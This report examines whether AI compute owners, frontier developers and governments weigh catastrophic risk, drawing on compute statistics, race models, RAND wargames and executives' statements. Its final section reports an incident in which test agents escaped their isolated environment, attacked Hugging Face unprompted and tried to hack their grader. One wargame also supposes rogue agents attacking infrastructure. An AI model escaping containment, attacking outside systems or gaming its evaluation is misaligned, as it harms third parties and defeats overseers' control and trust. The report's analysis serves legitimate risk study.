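# Do the people who control AI computing power and governments weigh AI safety in their decisions?

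## Who the decision-makers are and how to tell whether safety affects their choices

A few companies train the most capable AI systems, using very large collections of specialised chips. Two groups decide most of what happens with those chips: the executives who own, rent or allocate the computing power ("compute"), and the government officials who can restrict chip sales, buy or refuse AI products, or order a product off the market. Some researchers, and some of the executives themselves, have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or a permanent loss of human control, either because people misuse a system or because the system acts against human intentions. Most people in both groups must have heard this warning by now, but it is harder to establish whether it changes what they do.

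### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Analysts usually count compute in units of the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. They still use this unit even though the H100 was bringing in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). To convert other chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion ignores differences in memory, bandwidth and software, so it is only a rough guide to what a chip can do in practice.

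A cluster is a set of such chips wired together to work on one job. The largest fill whole campuses and are easier to measure by electrical power than by number of chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, puts Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), is second at 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, has 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two could be reversed. That order won't last long anyway, because the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

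Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The industry calls them hyperscalers, meaning companies that own very large data centres and use the capacity themselves or rent it out. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world total, or about 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in chips it designed (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). Chinese companies own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. Epoch AI thinks the smuggling may be significant but far too small to close the gap.

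The owners of AI chips often don't decide what to train on them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers (companies that train the most capable models of their time), own very little of the hardware they use. The table gives median estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and lists the chips' main owners.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
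|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their chips between frontier models, advertising systems and (in Google's case) cloud customers. The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest goes to things like recommending videos, running smaller models and generating images. A person can therefore control many AI chips without ever making a decision about a frontier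 model.

### What a company can start, release or stop

A frontier model goes through several stages, and a safety concern can interrupt any of them. In pre-training, the first and usually the longest, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, and a scoring procedure rewards the attempts that succeed, which makes the model more likely to do whatever earned the reward. After pre-training, developers also do much of their work on alignment, which means making a system act as its developers and users intend. This is hard partly because a model can earn a reward in ways that nobody wanted. Release means giving outsiders access through an app, through a paid connection for programmers, or by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up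 the model. A company can't recall published weights the way it can switch off an app.

When a company announces a "pause", it matters which activity stopped. Staff may keep using a model internally for months while its public release is on hold. The chips also rarely sit idle. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving users, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments, with a smaller share going to final training runs. A developer that halts one run can often use the chips for other work, in which case it gives up much less than the size of the cluster would suggest.

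Formally, the chief executive of a developer can order a run, a launch or a halt, and a board can dismiss the chief executive, but real authority varies. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and agreed to take him back within days. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind but depends on Google's management for his chips. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Anthropic gained public shareholders in November 2026, when it listed at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Companies seldom disclose who signed off on a run or what that person knew about the risks at the time.

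The companies that rent out chips don't normally choose what their tenants train, but they can influence them by refusing to expand a contract or by renting the capacity to a competitor. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on hardware over which OpenAI has no operational control, so completely shutting down an OpenAI model would require Microsoft's cooperation. Amazon, which rents chips to Anthropic, seems to have played a part in two of Anthropic's models being taken offline in June 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), US officials said that a "trusted partner" had found a way around one model's safeguards, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon. Amazon also develops its own models, so its motive is hard to determine.

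### What a state can do

Most of the large owners and developers are American, so the United States government has the most direct power over them. In October 2026 President Donald Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and including Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department administers export controls, has made some of the most consequential decisions so far.

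The simplest way for a government to put pressure on an AI company is to stop buying from it. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a "supply chain risk". MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* notes that officials typically apply that label to foreign threats.

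Export controls determine which countries get the chips. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. In November 2026 the department tightened the controls with a rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the H200 decision, the months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive that preceded it, and the November rule.

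Governments can also test models before release, or require a licence. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme with classified benchmarking. The law firm Skadden, in its client briefing *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to allow for up to 30 days of government access in their release schedules. Trump expressly disclaimed in the order any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements (Alston & Bird, another law firm, 2026). In its opening section, he refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). By October, however, Conner described the administration's approach in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) as a "de facto" licensing system, under a framework that officials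 had not published.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed that order, the government used its strongest power and directed Anthropic to suspend access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the restriction, which was based on export control law, on 30 June. Bloomberg's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, notes that the episode raised the question of whether the law allows such a restriction. Officials can also get results without using legal powers. Altman said that OpenAI gave its next model first to partners the administration had approved, because the government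 had asked it to.

Power supply gets less attention as a way to influence safety, but local officials and regulators can delay a site by holding up its grid connection or its own generators. A site that draws more electricity than San Diego cannot run without one or the other. Officials may delay it for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

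### Four things "weighing safety" can mean

People who argue about whether a leader "takes AI risk seriously" often mean different things by the phrase. They may mean that she has heard the argument for catastrophic risk, or that she believes it, giving catastrophe a probability she would find alarming in any other field. They may mean that she has declared safety a priority in a speech or a company charter. Or they may mean that the concern has decision weight, which is the extent to which her choice would have been different without it.

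A decision-maker's belief about AI safety may not match the weight safety has in their decisions. An executive can fully believe the argument and still launch on schedule because he expects a rival to launch anyway. Another can think the argument is nonsense but hold a model back because her best engineers believe it and would resign. The engineers' concern then has decision weight even though she doesn't share it. Declarations are the weakest evidence of the four, since they are easy to make and both believers and unbelievers have reasons to make them.

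Low decision weight also does not prove negligence. A decision-maker may study a model carefully, conclude that its chance of causing a catastrophe is one in a million, and release it because it will help doctors. Others can dispute that estimate, but the decision-maker did not ignore the risk. It is also a mistake to conclude from one unaltered launch that safety never matters to a company, because safety concerns might have changed an earlier launch or another feature of the same product.

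### A test for decision weight

Four questions help distinguish a decision made for safety from one that only looks that way. They apply equally to an AI company that stresses safety, a company that mocks it, and a government.

One sign of whether safety affected a choice is what someone decided: which activity stopped, for how long, and on whose authority. Another is what they gave up. An act that would be a loss for anyone who didn't hold the belief behind it (a costly signal) is better evidence than a statement. Claims about such losses need checking too. Anthropic says that keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to catch attempts to get round the model's safeguards "carries real costs for us with customers", but it gives no figure.

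The third question is what would have happened without the safety concern. This is usually the hardest to answer, because outsiders rarely see the original schedule. A written launch date or a timestamped test result helps much more than a company's later account of its intentions.

The last question is which other motives would explain the decision equally well. A company may fear lawsuits or bad publicity, want to protect its model from theft, or lack the chips to serve a popular product (Epoch AI estimated that rental prices for AI chips rose around 30% over the first months of 2026). Rivalry may lead it to rush to beat a competitor or to ask regulators to slow one down. Government decisions need the same scrutiny, as the June directive to Anthropic shows. Officials cited national security, and Anthropic understood their concern to be a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. But the directive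 followed months of open conflict between the company and the administration, and either the security concern or the conflict could have produced it.

An action is evidence of concern for safety to the extent that it is more likely with that concern than without it. Halden, an invented developer, plans to launch a model on 1 March. In late February, its testers find that the model helps beginners with a dangerous virus more than Halden's own safety rules allow. Halden postpones the launch by six weeks and cites safety. It had expected $50 million a week in new sales, so the delay appears to cost $300 million, though perhaps half of those sales will come later. Its January launch plan confirms the original date.

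Suppose that Halden's cloud provider also could not deliver the chips needed to serve the model until April, later than planned. Suppose too that a developer that cared about the virus would postpone in 80% of such cases, and that one that did not care, but was short of chips, would postpone in 60%. The ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, so an observer who began at even odds should move only to about 57% confidence that the concern made the difference. If the chips had been ready all along, an unconcerned developer might have postponed in only 10% of cases. The ratio would then be 8 and the observer's confidence about 89%. These percentages are made up, and nobody knows the real ones with any precision, but the example shows how much can depend on a delivery date that no press release would mention. If the chips had been ready but Halden's lawyers had warned in a memo that the test result would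 look terrible in court, the 10% would be higher, perhaps 50%, and the observer's confidence would fall to about 62%.

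## What race models and role-playing exercises predict

Before Halden's managers could announce a delay, they had to decide whether it was worth the money. The simplest model of that choice has a single decision-maker. Let δ be the amount by which a delay reduces the probability of a disaster, L the loss that the decision-maker would bear in the disaster, and C the cost of delaying. Then delay pays if

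δL > C

Suppose, with invented figures, that a delay costs $5 billion (C) and reduces the chance of disaster by one in a thousand (δ). Waiting breaks even for an executive who counts the disaster as a loss of C/δ, or $5 trillion. An executive who counts it as a loss of $1 trillion expects to save only $1 billion by waiting and so releases, while one who counts it as a loss of $100 trillion expects to save $100 billion and so waits.

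These two executives agree about the risk and differ only in whose losses they count. Shareholders can't lose more than their company is worth, and even Anthropic, at its listing price of $1.3 trillion, is worth well under $5 trillion. An executive who sincerely does the sum for her shareholders can therefore release a model that society as a whole would want held back, and her concern about the disaster, though real, has no decision weight. Society's C may also be larger than the company's, for instance if the delay holds up a useful medicine, so the public sum doesn't always favour waiting.

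The inequality leaves out competitors. If a rival is about to launch an equally dangerous model, waiting hardly changes the chance of a disaster, so δ is close to zero. C also goes up, because the rival takes the customers. Researchers use models of AI races to study what happens when every company reasons this way about the others.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this kind. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

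A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whichever team causes it, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s and the runner-up accepts defeat, the runner-up gets 1 − e with probability s and nothing otherwise, which averages s(1 − e). To win, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then just below s − Δ as well. Cutting is worthwhile if

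s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is greater than 1. This matches the formula min(1, Δ/e) in the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, which omits the intermediate algebra.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the race ends in disaster 75% of the time. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up would get a payoff of 0.1 by accepting defeat and almost 0.3 by cutting corners on safety, so it would cut corners. With the same lead but an enmity of 0.25, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

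In the first case, every team knows the exact probability of disaster and considers disaster the worst outcome, yet the winner still accepts a 75% chance of it. So a company that cuts corners in a race may fully believe the warnings. The model also implies that the same company will be more careful when it is further ahead. Outsiders could in principle check this, although the gap between rival developers is hard to measure.

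Having more teams or more information usually raises the probability of disaster. The table gives that probability, calculated from the paper's formulas, when enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

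Information is harmful here because a team can use it to judge when cutting corners would help it win. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and so does a leader that can see a close rival. Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they reduce it if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

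Much of this depends on disputable assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could differ between teams, that teams could be unsure of each other's capabilities, and that the race could unfold over time rather than go straight to its equilibrium. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* doubted that safety and speed are opposites, since a system may need some kinds of safety to work in the real world. Another suggested adding a government regulator. It would therefore be a mistake to read 75% or 42% as forecasts, but the reasoning about the runner-up doesn't depend on the exact figures.

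### When racers slow down

The assumption that each team chooses only once matters most, because it prevents teams from responding to their rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, two firms can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of what society can handle safely, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk never falls, and may rise, as the gap grows. The firms care only about profit, which grows at a rate α with a firm's own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

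The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in a single number, the effective hazard λ. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race as unattractive as the actual pattern of risk does.

If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Two firms that keep to the safety threshold advance at speed g instead of 1, and the profit growth they give up outweighs the risk they avoid. If λ is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm at the threshold would gain from slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between these two values, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

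In one example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going.

So selfish firms sometimes pace themselves because they believe the hazard is high. Arguments about catastrophic risk can therefore influence executives who care about no one else's welfare, by persuading them that λ is large. An executive who slows down may be doing so only because of his own L, so slowing down doesn't show that he cares about the public.

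Fudenberg and Koh nearly reverse the earlier result about information. In their model, a firm sees its rival's new capabilities only after a lag, when the rival deploys them. A longer lag lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before the other can respond, so at intermediate hazards the firms can pace only if the lag is short, though at high hazards they can pace whatever the lag. The two results are compatible. Knowing a rival's position is dangerous when a team can use it only to decide how much to skimp on safety, but useful when it lets firms check that both are keeping to a slower pace. Real developers can do both, so it isn't clear whether making them disclose their internal models would slow a race or speed it up.

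*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a simpler game with the same three zones, and researchers have observed how people play it. Two companies choose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which the race has a 20% chance of ending each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Unsafe development earns more in every round, but a company that used it may lose all its earnings at the end. The probability of that loss depends on how often the company chose unsafe development and on a maximum, p, fixed for that race.

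*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works out when being safe is a company's better choice, assuming each company is either always safe or always unsafe. An unsafe company loses its points with probability p. Against a safe rival, a company expects 59 points if it is safe and 121.6 × (1 − p) if it is unsafe, so being unsafe is better when p is below about 0.515. Against an unsafe rival, it expects only 5.4 points if it is safe and 68 × (1 − p) if it is unsafe, so being safe is better only when p is above about 0.921. Between these two values of p, companies do best by copying each other.

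The experiment's main finding was that falling behind drove players to develop unsafely, which supports the idea that the runner-up is a source of danger. But a reckless company in this game loses only its own earnings, which resembles a ruinous lawsuit more than a catastrophe that hits everyone. The players were also competing for points, so their choices are better evidence of how people respond to being behind than of how much risk a chief executive would accept.

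States may face a similar choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can race towards superintelligence or pause, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. The outcome depends on the gap between the two countries, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm an uncontrolled system would do and uncertainty about the technology. In such a model, a government has little reason to pause if it thinks that the winner gets a permanent advantage and that loss of control is unlikely, but it might want a treaty if those two beliefs changed.

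*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of two racing powers, acknowledges two simplifications: it has only two players, who are identical, and neither can speed up safety research by funding it. Fudenberg and Koh also treat the speed of safety progress as fixed. This seems to me a serious omission for this report's question, because a developer that cares about safety could spend on alignment research instead of slowing down, and neither model allows that choice.

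*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience for future gains, the harm that a developer's risk imposes on others, and competition with rivals. This is useful because each part calls for a different remedy. For example, making a company liable for damage increases the loss it would bear itself, but doesn't stop a rival from launching first. None of these models can establish how strong the pressures are on a particular executive, since nobody has measured how much she minds a rival winning, how patient she is, or how dangerous she believes the technology to be.

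### What people do when they play the leaders

Role-playing exercises put people in the position that the models describe and record what they do. In the exercise Intelligence Rising, players run states (the United States and China) and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, so company heads and governments have to deal with each other directly. Facilitators who had overseen 43 games over four years reported in 2024 that races destabilised the simulated world, and that players often reached international agreements but had difficulty keeping them robust. Because this evidence comes from the facilitators' experience of many games, it is better for spotting recurrent patterns than for estimating how often a given type of leader chose safety.

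The research organisation RAND has run the largest recent series of role-playing exercises. Rich Girven, who works at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player-hours. Most of the published exercises have players act as senior American officials advising the president, so they test governments rather than companies.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a role-playing exercise, beginning in spring 2025, each with different players. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each run lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the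 second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through the world's digital systems.

The players took the threat seriously once it had arrived. In all four runs they wanted to shut down infected systems and attack the rogue agents, with options ranging from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to cooperate with China, and asked for a back channel that the two governments could set up in advance. But cooperation depended on knowing that an AI was responsible. The players regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan, which would have made cooperation very difficult. Even though AI had caused the disaster, at least some players in every run argued for developing it quickly for cyberdefence.

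That scenario begins after the harm has occurred, whereas heeding the warnings about catastrophe would require leaders to give something up beforehand. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise that comes closer to this harder choice. Over six runs, players learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks) within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked the government for support.

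In a RAND exercise, players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or obstructing China's. Players who emphasised the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. This would be stronger evidence that beliefs about catastrophe affect recommendations if RAND had assigned the beliefs at random, since people who fear AI may also be more inclined to trust diplomacy.

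Fear of losing a lead could also make players aggressive. In RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, which the newsletter post *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes, China has built an AI system that rapidly repairs weaknesses in its networks, and cyberattacks then hit American industry and Taiwan. Over six sessions in 2025, many players argued for sabotaging the Chinese system or for using American access to Chinese networks before that access disappeared. They had no reliable information about what the system could do and no proof that China was behind the attacks. Their response is roughly what a race model with high enmity would predict, though much of the enmity was written into the scenario.

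Two RAND reports each draw on 26 games. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers games played between June 2025 and February 2026, and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers games played between April 2025 and May 2026. The players in the economic games included former officials, business leaders and think-tank researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. They worried that adopting AI quickly would destabilise their own societies and that slowing down would give China an advantage, and they found no easy way to avoid both.

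Some of the players had held the kind of job they were playing, which makes the exercises a better guide to how a real cabinet or boardroom would act. But RAND asked for only "light roleplay", and Smith and colleagues explain that players did not have to imitate any past or present office-holder, so the results are a poor guide to what Howard Lutnick or Scott Bessent would do. RAND also invited many people because they already worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it. The funders of Robot Insurgency included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long paid for work on AI risk, although RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings.

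A bigger problem is that players can recommend closing a data centre without losing revenue, an election or a job, so C in the opening inequality is close to zero for them. Players are also told facts that real leaders would argue about for weeks, such as whether an AI acted on its own. Both features should make players more willing to act on safety than the people they represent. Some players' decision to accelerate anyway in Two Moonshots is therefore more informative than players' willingness to cooperate against a rogue AI that has already attacked Los Angeles.

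Real company leaders also hold exercises. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, relaying an October 2026 Axios report, describes leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers privately preparing for a rogue AI that damages banks, telecommunications or power supplies. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds such exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. The companies evidently consider a catastrophe plausible enough to rehearse. However, a rehearsal costs far less than a delayed launch. Part of the planning also covers how to deal with Congress after a major incident, which a company would want to prepare for even if it cared only about staying in business.

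## What company heads and political leaders say about catastrophic risk

The executives who privately rehearse for a rogue AI also talk about the danger publicly, some since the mid-2010s. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published their best-known joint warning, a one-sentence statement. The signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

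The table shows which company leaders signed. It combines a record by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has itself called for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), with *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an essay by the journalist Garrison Lovely published in Obsolete in late 2024.

| Company | Leaders who signed | Chief executive |
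|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Wojciech Zaremba | Signed |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Lila Ibrahim | Signed, but Sundar Pichai of Google did not |
| xAI | Igor Babuschkin, Tony Wu | Elon Musk did not sign |
| Microsoft | Kevin Scott | Satya Nadella did not sign |
| Meta | None listed | Mark Zuckerberg did not sign |

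The heads of Amazon and Nvidia did not sign either. Bill Gates signed, but he had held no formal position at Microsoft since 2020. Apart from Musk, the heads of companies that mainly train frontier models signed, while the heads of companies that own or sell most of the chips did not. Musk may have agreed without signing, since two months earlier he had backed an open letter calling for a moratorium on new language models.

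Signing did not commit anyone to spend money, disclose anything or stop a training run. But it shows that the signatories had heard the argument for catastrophic risk and were willing to agree with it publicly, so ignorance of it cannot explain what they did afterwards.

### The heads of the frontier developers

Altman has changed his tone at least twice. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". That same year, OpenAI promised in *Planning for AGI and beyond* to "operate as if these risks are existential". By November 2023, shortly before the board dismissed him, he no longer expected everyone to go extinct and thought the world was heading for its best period ever. In a September 2024 essay, the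 only drawback he named was disruption to jobs. Lovely collected most of these remarks in Obsolete's *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk*.

Altman's position on regulation also changed, which matters more than his change in tone. In 2023 he urged senators to introduce federal licensing and outside audits. Two years later he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute. Lovely links the softer tone to OpenAI's approaching profitability and Altman's growing closeness to power, but acknowledges that Altman may have changed his mind after seeing how the models behaved. Both explanations could be true, and Altman's public remarks don't show how much each contributed.

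Amodei's public position also softened, then moved further back toward caution. In October 2023 he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. His estimate covered misuse, wars that AI might provoke and a society unable to cope, as well as models acting on their own. In November 2024 he declined to give a figure and called slowing down the last thing he wanted to do. By January 2026 he was warning of civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly, in a 38-page essay reported by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a full day to say hello. He wanted compulsory testing, outside assessment and government powers to restrict dangerous models, according to Business Standard. Three months later he asked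 the whole industry to slow down.

Hassabis has been more consistent. He has compared AI to nuclear energy and argued that the world must not respond to it as slowly as it did to climate change. He has also called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". Musk has been warning about AI the longest, though he also founded a frontier developer. He called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, told senators in 2023 that there was some chance it would kill everyone, and in 2024 put the chance of AI going bad at 10–20%.

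Leaders in China say less, but that is weak evidence of how concerned they are. FLI cites a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, not to speak to the media without approval. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, nevertheless signed FLI's statement in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. This demand is much more specific than the one in the 2023 statement.

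### The owners and sellers of compute

In 2016 an interviewer asked Zuckerberg whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical. He answered "more hysterical" and compared the worriers to people in the 1800s fretting about plane crashes before anyone had built a plane. By April 2024 he claimed only that nothing Meta or its rivals were working on for the next year came close to posing an existential risk. That assurance covered about a year, so it doesn't apply to the models of 2026. He also thought concern about bioweapons made sense, and he worried about an untrustworthy government or company controlling the strongest AI.

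Nadella's position depended on the question. In February 2023 he agreed that runaway AI would be "a real problem" and wanted to start with uses where people were clearly in charge. In June he said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI and looked forward to abundance for eight billion people. When asked about the downsides of AI in April 2023, Pichai said humanity might at some point lose control of it. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, he said the biggest risk could be missing out.

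Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of a murderous AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and said in December 2023 that AI was more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, wrote enthusiastically about AI to shareholders in April 2024 without mentioning extinction. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a *New Yorker* writer in 2023 that he had never worried about AI, and compared a robot running on it to a microwave oven. But according to the same article, he also told an audience that no AI should be able to learn without human involvement.

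These men would lose money if AI development slowed, because developers would order fewer chips and rent less space in data centres. Huang would probably sound relaxed whether he had studied the risk carefully or never thought about it, so his calm is weak evidence that the risk is small. It is also weak evidence that he would ignore a serious warning about a particular product. If Huang publicly expressed alarm, that would be far more informative, because it would go against his interests.

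A person who thinks AI could kill enormous numbers of people may still want it developed faster. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called AI an existential risk in May 2023, meaning that it might harm or kill a great many people. In November 2024 he argued at Harvard that a lead of a few months over China could bring a "very, very profound advantage". Schmidt worries mainly about bad actors misusing AI, and someone with that worry can reasonably want his own country to lead. Someone who mainly fears losing control of the system has much less reason to want that.

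FLI and Lovely both chose their quotations by hand, and many are answers to an interviewer's question. Their collections can show what a leader has been willing to say and whether it changed, but not how often the leader raised the subject unprompted. A leader who gives more interviews will also leave more contradictions on record.

### The exchange of September 2026

In late July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026). Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)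 reported their remarks alongside the economic stakes, with roughly 40% of the stock market tied to expectations about AI.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident over the summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and, without being asked to, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the system that was grading their work.

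The damage was minimal, but Amodei argued that a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could do far more. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. The weakness of this forecast is that it assumes developers won't correct the faults quickly enough as abilities grow. Amodei wanted more time for that work and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He considered earlier calls for a pause premature because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the problem.

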